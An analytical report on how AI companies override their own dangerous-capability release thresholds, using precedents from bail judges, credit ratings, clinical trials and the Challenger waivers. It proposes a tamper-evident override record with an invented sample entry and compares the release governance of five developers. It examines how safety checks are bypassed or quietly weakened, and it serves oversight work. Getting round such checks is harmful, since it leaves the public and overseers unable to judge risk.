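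A company might also reply, correctly, that overridden models needn't be as safe as clean passes to be worth releasing. This is the best argument for allowing overrides. Without them, the company wrongly holds back nine acceptable models, and people lose the benefits of those models. The skilled overrides in the example release 5.4 of the nine but also 0.8 hazardous models, or nearly seven acceptable models for each hazardous one. They are worth making if a hazardous release does less than about seven times as much harm as an acceptable one does good. For blind overrides, the break-even ratio is barely above one.

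Whether seven is a good rate depends on what the threshold requires. If it requires a misuse filter, wrongly flagging a model only delays its release by the few weeks it takes to build the filter. Even a 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people is an expected loss of 50 lives, which is hard to justify to save a few weeks. If the threshold requires the company to shelve a model that would have sped up medical research, shelving it could do more expected harm than releasing it.

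*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large American city who could override a computer's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was simply more lenient does not look less accurate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, measured by how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden at random.

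Skilled overrides did occur, but they were rare. The good judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a violent crime. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found something similar at 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants, where managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendation ended up with worse employees on average.

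Neither group had much financial stake in a particular answer. Credit rating agencies did, because they were paid by the firms whose products they rated. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided into slices by risk. A leading agency used a model to calculate how much of each bundle could be rated AAA, the top rating, and then often adjusted the result. In a 2009 draft, they counted 84% of the adjustments as upward and found that the AAA slice was on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If analysts had been correcting an over-strict model, those bundles should have held up about as well as the others.

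An AI company deciding on its own launch is closer to the agency's position than to the judges'. But the bail algorithm predicts behaviour that courts have recorded for thousands of earlier defendants. Dangerous-capability tests have no such history, so the company's judgment may improve on them more easily than a judge's improves on the algorithm.

An outsider can't tell how good a company's judgment is by counting its overrides. In the example, the skilled company overrides 6.2 of its 17 flags and the blind one 5.1, so the company with better judgment looks worse. Angelova and colleagues likewise found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. Only a record of each override, including the model, the reasons and the results, could show whether the company's experts should be allowed to override. Even then the evidence would come in slowly, because nobody sees how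 a model that was held back would have behaved if released. The bail study got around this problem because the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, but AI models aren't assigned to decision-makers that way.

### Switched outcomes and abandoned plans

Medical researchers have a longer history than AI developers of announcing a rule and then departing from it. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and name the *primary outcome* by which they will judge the treatment. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report whichever came out well. They may change outcomes later, but the CONSORT guidelines, a widely adopted standard for reporting trials, require them to declare and explain the change in the published paper.

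Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether they did. They checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading medical journals listed as endorsing CONSORT. They compared each trial's published results with the plan as it stood before the trial began, using the protocol if they could get it and the public registry if not. They counted only undeclared departures from the plan, and treated a declared change as correct reporting whatever the reason for it.

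They found some in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Researchers also added outcomes but declared only 14% of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial. These figures don't show how many trials reached the wrong conclusion, which Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge. They cite a 2015 review of earlier studies. Eight of those studies examined how switching outcomes affected results and found that it favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

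The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* received seven between them and published them all online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 of its letters, and *JAMA* rejected all 11.

An AI company could give most of the reasons the editors gave. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also argued that the discrepancies in one disputed trial didn't justify changing its interpretation, and cautioned readers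 against relying on the project's assessments. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial.

The project's leaders took part in the dispute they describe, so their account of the editors' mistakes needs some caution. But they published their coding for every outcome, and after months of scrutiny by people motivated to find errors, they accept only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams they had criticised. Several asked in effect to be trusted, saying that they had not meant to manipulate the findings or that the main result was unaffected. The researchers behind a blood-pressure trial argued that they had fixed their outcomes before anyone unlocked the data and learned which patients had received which drug. That is a better defence than most, because it is hard to choose outcomes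 to suit results you haven't seen. But CONSORT covers any change made after the trial starts, and a trial team can learn a good deal before the formal unblinding, much as AI developers learn about a model before its final test.

Psychologists adopted a similar practice, *preregistration*, in which researchers file their plan in a public archive before they see the data. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because these were hard to identify or had too little detail to check. Two raters compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on six points, including sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical analysis.

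Two of the 27 studies followed their plans throughout, and one disclosed every departure from its plan. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12). All of these papers carried a badge showing that a plan existed, but few readers would have looked at the plan.

Claesen and colleagues also asked the original authors to check the assessments, and 19 of the 23 they contacted replied. The replies led them to change 14 of their 162 ratings, and disagreements remained over 8. Some authors had changed the analysis because a reviewer suggested it. Others thought a detail, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address, was too trivial to mention, and several didn't consider a sample slightly larger than planned to be a deviation. Little of this sounds like cheating, and Claesen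 and colleagues don't claim it was. They also admit that their method was unfair to precise plans, which were easier to fault because they gave authors of vague plans the benefit of the doubt.

Checking the plan early may help. For a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and guarantees to publish whatever they find. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of papers without preregistration. Researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

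None of these percentages is an estimate of how often AI companies override thresholds. A clinical trial in the COMPare sample had about 14 planned outcomes, any of which could go unreported, and a psychology study departed from its plan if it tested 81 children instead of 80. Overrides are rarer and more consequential, since they change whether or how a company releases a model. The stronger parallel is in how people behaved. Authors who had published a plan seldom disclosed departures from it, several journals that had endorsed the standard didn't enforce it, and both authors and journals defended departures as harmless. They may often have been right, but readers had to trust them.

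Goldacre and colleagues could start from a dated public plan because American law and the journals' policies require researchers to register their trials. Outsiders often can't check AI releases the same way because the published framework omits the score that triggers a flag.

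## What a complete override record contains

A company making a release decision knows facts that outsiders don't, such as the score that triggers a flag, the result, and who chose to go ahead. It can lose track of these facts if they are scattered across emails, meetings and drafts of a model report. An *override record* is a dated log that keeps them together. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their survey of open problems in AI risk management to keep its size manageable, but banking and spaceflight offer useful precedents.

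### What "every" includes

A complete override record includes refused requests as well as approved ones, so staff should open an entry when someone asks for an override and keep it if the approver refuses. Suppose product staff at one company asked for ten overrides last year and the approver granted one, while staff at another company asked for one and received it. A log of approvals would have one entry at each company, although the first company's approver is clearly doing more to enforce the thresholds. Refused requests also show which thresholds staff most often try to override, and whether a team that was refused in April asked again in May with a different reason.

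Besides cautious decisions, the record should include scope rulings and late tests, which are easier to forget. If someone rules that a model is only an update and the framework doesn't cover it, nobody runs the test, so there is no result to override. There is also no result to override if a test is still running on launch day. Each case needs an entry naming the person who made the ruling or let the launch go ahead.

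The company also has to count what it checked. Picture a grid with a row for each model it released in a year and a column for each threshold in its framework. An invented company with four models and fifteen thresholds has 60 cells to fill:

| What happened | Cells |
|---|---|
| Clean pass | 44 |
| Flagged, and the company made the required response | 7 |
| Flagged, and the company released the model without the response | 3 |
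| Test unfinished at release | 2 |
| Model ruled outside the threshold's scope | 4 |

The company overrode three of its ten flags, so its override rate is 30%. If it announced only that it had made three overrides, readers couldn't tell what share of its flags it had overridden. It could also make the rate look lower, at 5%, by dividing by all 60 cells instead of the ten flags.

Six cells have no result, so the company's true rate of releasing models without the required response is between 30% and 56%. The rate is 30% (3 of 10 cases) if none of the six tests would have flagged the model, and 56% (9 of 16) if all of them would have. Tests that feed the same threshold should share a cell, because otherwise the company could count one proper response more than once.

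Even an exact override rate is only a rough guide when there are few flags. A company that overrides three of ten flags in a year could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For a developer that releases a handful of models, reading the entries is more useful than comparing rates.

### One entry, filled in

The same invented company tests how many of 200 computer-intrusion tasks a model can complete without help. If a model completes 20% or more, the company may offer its network tools only to vetted customers. A new model scores 23%, and the company releases it to everyone.

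| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Permissive: release without a required response |
| Threshold, and date fixed | "If the model completes 20% or more of the 200 tasks, only vetted customers may use its network tools." Fixed 3 February |
| Result | 14 May: 46 of 200 tasks (23%), with a 95% interval of 18% to 29% |
| Response required | Vet customers before giving them network tools |
| Decision | 21 May: release to all customers on 28 May, without vetting |
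| Reason | 15 tasks had published solutions. Without those tasks, the model completed 34 of 185 (18%) |
| Evidence | List of the 15 tasks with the dates of publication; full test logs. No rerun on new tasks |
| Decided by | J. Marsh, chief risk officer, at the request of the head of product |
| Dissent | Two of the five testers: "The solutions were already public when we trained the last model, which scored 11%. They don't explain the rise." |
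| Compensating safeguards | Daily cap on use of the network tools; staff review suspicious accounts within 24 hours |
| Expires | 30 June, after which only vetted customers keep the tools |
| Who was told | Board safety committee and all five testers, 22 May |
| Later outcome | 18 June: rerun on 200 new tasks, 44 completed (22%). The company restricted the tools the next day |

Staff should copy the threshold word for word from the version in force, because a paraphrase may unintentionally soften it. They should also include that version's date so readers can confirm that the threshold came before the result.

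The interval shows how far the score might move if the company drew another 200 tasks of the same kind. The model still counts as flagged even though the interval includes 20%, because the rule was about the score. If being within the margin of error were a reason not to flag this model, it would also be a reason to flag a model that scored 18%. That model's interval would be about 13% to 24%, and few companies would add safeguards on that basis.

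The record has a separate field for the response the rule required, because readers need it to judge how far the company departed from the rule. Skipping customer vetting is a smaller departure than releasing a model that should have been shelved under the rule.

The record separates the reason from the evidence so that someone else can check the reason. The reason here is decent, since published solutions do spoil a test and a sceptical colleague could look up the 15 tasks. But the company should have rerun the spoiled test before launch. Marsh has to write the reason before the release because anyone writing it in July would know the outcome.

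The record names one person as the decider, even if a committee discussed the matter, so that there is someone to ask about it later. Dissenters should write their own objections, since the person they disagree with is poorly suited to summarise them. In this case the testers had the better argument. If the solutions were already public when the company trained its last model, they can't explain why the score doubled.

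A compensating safeguard is a measure the company takes in place of the required response. The entry should show what is still missing. The daily cap slows an attacker down, but it doesn't reveal who the attacker is, which vetting might have done.

The last field starts blank, and somebody has to fill it in later. "No misuse found" would be weak evidence that the override was safe, because a competent intruder tries to avoid detection. The rerun is better evidence, and it suggests that the original flag was right.

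Without the override record, the company might write in its model report, "After we removed tasks with published solutions, the model scored 18% on our intrusion evaluation, below our threshold of 20%." That is true, but readers would take the result for a clean pass, which makes the company's passes less reliable as a group. They wouldn't know that the score under the rule was 23%, that the rule called for vetting, or that two testers had objected. Unless the company updated the report, they wouldn't find out about the 22% either.

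### Protecting the record

An override record could often embarrass the people who keep it, so they need a way to prove that they haven't altered it.

The record must first prove that each threshold was set before the test. To do this without revealing a sensitive number, a company can publish a *hash* of the file containing the threshold, which is a short string that a computer calculates from the text. Changing one character produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. If the company publishes the hash in February and shows the file to an auditor in June, the auditor can recalculate the hash and check that the two match.

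If the only unknown in the file is a percentage, an outsider could hash all the likely versions and see which one matches the published hash, so the company should add a long random code to the text before hashing it. The company could also publish hashes of five different values for the same threshold and later reveal whichever one suited it. To prevent this, it should number its hashes and publish only one for each threshold at a time.

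Staff should be able to add entries but not edit them. They correct mistakes in a new entry and leave the old one in place. Including a hash of the previous entry in each new one makes tampering easy to detect, because a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. None of this helps if nobody recorded the override, but an auditor can look for released models with empty cells in the grid.

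The approver should be a named person outside the product team whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, because someone who runs the product would in effect be approving their own request.

Overrides should also expire automatically. In the sample entry, vetting takes effect on 30 June unless someone who wants the override to continue makes a new entry with new reasons. This is only possible if the company can still change the release. It can withdraw network tools that run on its own servers, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. An override for an open-weight model is therefore permanent, and the approver should have to acknowledge that in the expiry field.

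Finally, someone other than the approver should review the override rate for each threshold every few months.

### What bank supervisors asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, briefly discuss overrides in their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, so it corresponds to the dangerous-capability test, not to the AI system being tested. Staff override the model when they use their own judgment to ignore, alter or reverse its output, for example by lending to someone it scored as too risky.

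The supervisors expected some overrides with virtually any model and took them as a sign that the model had limitations or wasn't working as intended. They told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. They thought a model often needed revision if its override rate was high or if staff consistently improved on its results by overriding it.

A high override rate at an AI company could likewise mean that a threshold is in the wrong place, or it could mean that the threshold is fine and the launch dates are too tight. A bank can investigate by counting defaults among the loans it made by overriding the model. An AI company has far fewer releases and may have hardly any disasters to count, so it needs other evidence, such as the rerun in the sample entry.

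The supervisors also recommended running an adjusted model alongside the original and comparing both with actual outcomes. AI companies could do something similar. A developer that raises a threshold could apply the old and new levels to all its past models and record which release decisions would have changed. If only the latest decision would have changed, the reviewer should ask why.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to log changes to a model's code so that auditors could check them, and to keep an inventory that listed the people responsible and any exceptions to policy. Staff could let a bank use a model that had not been through the normal checks only temporarily, under controls such as a deadline for finishing the checks and limits on the model's use. The supervisors told banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and warned that too much of it can lead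 staff to discount a model's output. Staff at an AI company could similarly come to discount a threshold that the company keeps treating as reached when the tests suggest otherwise.

None of this is current guidance, because the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, also called *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on overrides. Its closest remark is that documentation can support the tracking of "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". It also excludes generative and agentic AI models as too new and fast-changing.

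The agencies now promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. Their covering letter cites fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, but gives no specific reason for dropping the passage on overrides. They may have thought it too prescriptive for guidance meant to vary from bank to bank. The reasoning in the 2011 passage still seems sound, but an AI company can no longer cite it as something American supervisors expect of banks.

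### Six waivers before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in its right booster rocket failed. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and engineers had originally counted on the second to hold if the first failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, described in its 1986 report how NASA came to accept damage to these rings.

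In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint at the nozzle end of a space shuttle booster that had flown in April. The first sealing ring had apparently never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.070 inches. The gas had also damaged the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a *launch constraint*. Marshall defined this in writing as an open problem that blocked a launch until engineers had resolved it or had good grounds to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight.

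Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, six in a row before *Challenger*'s last. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant his project had to address the problem at each pre-flight review, and that it had done so. But the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing documents for those reviews. NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level of management. According to the commission, neither the shuttle programme manager nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

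Marshall did record the problem in a tracking system, where the damaged joint had its own number, and it issued monthly reports of open problems. The Presidential Commission found that none of the 1984 and 1985 reports went to the programme's managers at the level above. One copy went to Johnson Space Center, where those managers worked, but it was addressed to a flight control engineer. NASA had cut back its reporting requirements in 1983, and the official who proposed the change later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

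The tracking system also wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed. In December 1985, Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, proposed the closure even though its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal but that staff had entered the closure anyway, so nobody raised the constraint at *Challenger*'s review. The dates only partly support his account, because staff logged Thiokol's request on 18 December but didn't mark the problem as closed until 23 January, eight days after the top-level review.

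Other gaps correspond to fields in an override record. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, testified that O-ring erosion never entered a log that would have come to his office, because the booster project hadn't classified it as an anomaly. Nobody had told him about that scope ruling. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying when the rings were colder than 53°F. Their managers first agreed, then reversed themselves and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Marshall's director saw the recommendation the next morning and told the commission that it was why he hadn't passed the concern on. The officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

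The waivers did not directly cause the accident. The constraint concerned a nozzle joint, while the joint that failed was between two sections of the rocket's case, and the tracking report for those joints had no constraint. However, the two kinds of joint depended on similar seals and predictions. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the prediction had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the case joints too.

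The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. The commission was judging in hindsight, but the launch director testified that he wouldn't have gone ahead below 53°F if he had known of the concern. The commission also found that no system had forced all levels of management to consider constraints and waivers. An AI company can create a duty to read the record by blocking a release until a senior person outside the project has signed the override entry.

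### Objections to keeping a record

A form with thirteen fields may lead to box-ticking, and the shuttle programme gives some support for this concern. In October 1985 Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" and complained, "We are creating more instructional paper than engineering data." Staff who are judged by how many entries they have open will close entries, and the request to close the O-ring problem also came from a wish to clear items that had been open for more than six months.

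A company can reduce the burden by requiring the full form only when it departs from a rule or someone asks it to, so that each of the 44 clean passes in the grid takes one line. It shouldn't set targets for closing entries. It can test whether the entries are useful by asking an employee who had no part in the decision to read one and explain why the company released the model. If they can't, or if the same reason appears in every entry, staff are treating the form as a formality. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and advised banks to give them incentives to document it properly.

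Staff may also be less frank if their objections go into a permanent file. A tester might fear for her promotion, and a company lawyer might advise everyone to raise concerns by telephone. Thiokol's engineers were frank on paper, at least with their own management. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president in an internal memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", but the memo was not an entry in a file that NASA would read. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

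So a record may lose some candour, but what remains is more likely to reach someone who can act on it. Letting dissenters sign with their role instead of their name would help, although in a team of five it would do little to conceal who they are. The company can also keep the full text of objections internal and publish less. It should record whom it asked for objections as well as who made them. Even so, a blank dissent field is only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

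The best-supported objection to an override procedure is that it makes overrides routine. Once there is a form and an approver, staff may see an override as a service they can request. Mulloy's waivers seem to have become routine in this way, and the Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time".

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, six in a row would still succeed 78% of the time (0.96⁶), and even at 1 in 10 they would succeed 53% of the time. An approver who cites earlier overrides that did no harm is relying on the same kind of evidence, so an uneventful release shouldn't count as a reason for the next one.

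A company can design the record to make repeated overrides harder. Each entry could show how many times in a row the company has overridden the same threshold, and each renewal could require new evidence and a more senior approver. After two consecutive overrides, the company could have to either enforce the threshold or openly rewrite it for future models. Under that rule, Mulloy would have had to choose before the third flight. Getting rid of the record wouldn't make overrides rarer, since people can get used to unrecorded exceptions just as easily.

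## Who may override a threshold, and what companies promise to say about it

AI companies write little specifically about overrides in their safety frameworks, but they do describe how they approve releases. Whoever has the final say on a release can also override a threshold. The chance that anyone else finds out depends on whether a safety body can block the decision, whether the company has to record it, and whom the company has to tell.

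As of 20 November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August, so the April 2025 version still applies, alongside the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version, and xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, put its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* into effect on 30 June. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026, but the table gives the older policy, as described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

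| Framework | Who makes the final decision? | Can a safety body block it? | Must a departure be written down? | Who inside is told? | Is the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | "the CEO or a person designated by them" | The advisory group can't; the board "may reverse a decision" | Reasons for accepting risk, but no separate entry for a departure | A board committee has "visibility into processes" | Reasons for major releases and changes to the rules, but no promise to publish individual departures |
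| Anthropic, 2025 (since replaced), from Stelling and colleagues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer approves releases; no standing body challenges the two of them | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Summaries of test results |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | "the appropriate governance function" | That function has to accept the risk first, but its members are unnamed | A yearly review draws on a "record of adherence to the framework" | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | The company "aims" to tell governments about some unmitigated risks |
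| Meta, version 2 | The Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk | A launch review has to verify the safeguards; no safety body has a stated veto | "rationale for deployment decisions"; a protocol for reporting non-compliance is in development | The two deciders and an internal governance team | The rationale, with redactions |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Nobody named | None named | Assessment results "will be documented" | Not stated | No promise to publish departures |

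### Who decides, and who can stop them

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and is responsible for resourcing the work. The group had this advisory role before the current framework, as OpenAI (2025) described in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

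Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it can't delay a release by prolonging its review. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the chief executive can bypass both the risk evaluations and the advice. Some such clause is sensible, because a committee that could stop a launch by failing to meet would have a veto it never had to justify. But OpenAI could have solved that problem by setting a deadline for the group to respond, instead of letting leadership go ahead without asking it.

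OpenAI requires a model at High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and leadership makes the final decision on what is sufficient. Suppose the group tells the chief executive that the misuse filter for such a model needs two more weeks of work, and he releases the model anyway. If he believes the filter is already good enough, he has overruled his advisers but followed the rule. He has overridden the threshold only if he agrees that the filter is not good enough yet and still releases the model.

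Outsiders would want to know about both decisions, since in each case the people who had studied the filter thought it wasn't ready. But OpenAI could truthfully report no overrides in a year when leadership rejected the group's advice five times. A record of overrides at a company like this also needs to include rejected safety recommendations.

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership. But the committee has to know there is something to ask about, and "visibility into processes" is less than a notice each time leadership rejects the group's advice. Formal powers may also be of little use in a confrontation. Coggins and colleagues point out that the board failed in 2023 when it publicly tried to hold the chief executive to account.

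The advisory group may not see every case either. In its November 2026 post on safety reviews, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee.

Google DeepMind's check looks firmer, but its strength depends on who applies it. A model that has reached one of the levels for misuse goes to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Google DeepMind doesn't name the function or say who sits on it. If its members are safety staff, they can veto a release, but if they are the executives who want to launch, the check isn't independent. The same function can let a few trusted testers use a model before anyone has assessed whether it reaches a dangerous level.

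Meta describes the power to approve a model in two ways. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve it. In another, the director carries out deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The director could approve a release alone under the first passage but not under the second. Under either, the director is a weak check on the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director. Meta also requires a risk review before every launch, to show that the company has dealt with the risks and put the safeguards in place.

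xAI will go ahead only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it doesn't say by whom. It also promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", although its framework contains no tiers. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does set them out. Without tiers or a named decider, an outsider would struggle to identify an xAI release that broke the rule.

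### What the companies write down, and who reads it

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI draws on the advisory group's recommendations in its written justification for accepting a model's risks, but it doesn't commit to recording that leadership rejected one of them. It also assesses the framework at least every twelve months, and it will draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the lapse or the plan. If nobody notices an override when it happens, the company might not find it until the next assessment, up to a year later.

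OpenAI makes a stronger promise about changes to the rules. It will publish any material update to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It will also present the update to the board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. Under these rules, OpenAI would have to announce raising a threshold for all future models, but not overriding it for a single model.

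Because the company has 30 days to publish a change, it could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 8 June, and publish the change on 1 July without breaking its promise. For more than three weeks, readers of the model report might compare the result with a threshold they didn't know was new. Publishing the change before the first release that relies on it would close this gap with little extra work.

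Google DeepMind reviews its own adherence at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that its adherence has been seriously undermined. The review draws partly on a "record of adherence to the framework", so the company seems to expect to keep something like an override record. It reports the results to internal governance bodies. Separately, it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That condition would miss most overrides, because a company that releases a flagged model has usually persuaded itself that the risk is acceptable and so would see nothing to report.

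Meta makes the broadest public promise of the four companies whose current frameworks are in the table. It promises that its preparedness reports will give the reasons for each deployment decision, in each area of risk, and describe the internal process that recommended the release. It also promises to explain any redactions as far as it safely can. A candid report would reveal an override, but a company can explain why it released a model without mentioning that its rule called for something else, as the invented company with the 18% score did.

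Meta is also developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports will go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer wrongly waived a safeguard would therefore be reporting it to that same officer. Including the governance team helps, but letting employees report to the board would help more.

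### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. Coggins and colleagues quote the conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before making the adjustment, and must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

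If OpenAI met these conditions, it could lower its safeguards under a written exception, without an override. It has also promised to tell the public if it does so, which is one of the few promises by a developer to announce that it is applying a weaker standard than usual. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

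Google DeepMind already considers competitors' models in its ordinary judgment of risk, so it doesn't need an exception. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Likewise, for security, it can be enough to protect a model as well as others protect comparable ones. A release justified this way follows the rule, so the company has no departure to announce. Meta has a milder version. One way a model can reach Meta's Critical level is by "uniquely" enabling a catastrophic attack, and a model that only matches a competitor's might not do that.

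The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, a filter on a second model with the same knowledge won't stop many attackers. It works less well when every company uses it. Suppose four developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 70%. The other three could drop to 71% and truthfully claim to be more protective than the weakest. Each of these drops might add little risk when judged alone, but together they would leave no well-protected model. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

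The comparison can also go out of date. The competitor may repair its filter a month later, leaving the company that relaxed its safeguards with the weakest safeguards on the market. A company that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor should therefore name the model it is relying on and restore its safeguards if that model becomes better protected. With OpenAI's public acknowledgement, outsiders would at least know when to start checking, whereas Google DeepMind could make the same comparison without telling them.

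### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic divided responsibility for releases more clearly than most of its competitors did. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that documented a comparable risk officer in detail. But they couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge the people who did, and an officer who approves releases is badly placed to do both.

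Anthropic staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's 2025 policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also provided a route to the board for complaints about the officer, a step that Meta's planned protocol lacks.

The biggest change in version 3.0, in February 2026, was to Anthropic's promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for a model. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

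The case for the change is that one company's pause may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, the competitors would soon have models with the same dangerous abilities, perhaps with weaker protections, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry handled them. A promise to stop regardless of what others do might also be one that no company would keep once stopping became expensive. This was partly why Williams and Freund preferred a company that admitted its limits.

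The main problem with the new promise is that it doesn't apply when it is most needed. Companies are under the greatest pressure to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the condition applied, because much of what determines a lead is secret, including how good each company's unreleased models are.

The change also affects any count of overrides, because a company that proceeds without adequate safeguards would have broken the old promise but may be following the new one. If two companies behaved identically, the one with the older policy would have the worse record. Comparing override rates across the two versions would likewise make Anthropic look more compliant, even if nothing had changed in practice.

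Anthropic now relies less on firm commitments and more on explaining itself. Version 3.0 introduced the periodic Risk Reports and requires outside experts to review them in some circumstances. These reports can cover things that a launch document misses, such as how the company uses several models internally. But a report may come out months after a decision, when customers are already using the model, and a reviewer who finds an override then can only recommend undoing it.

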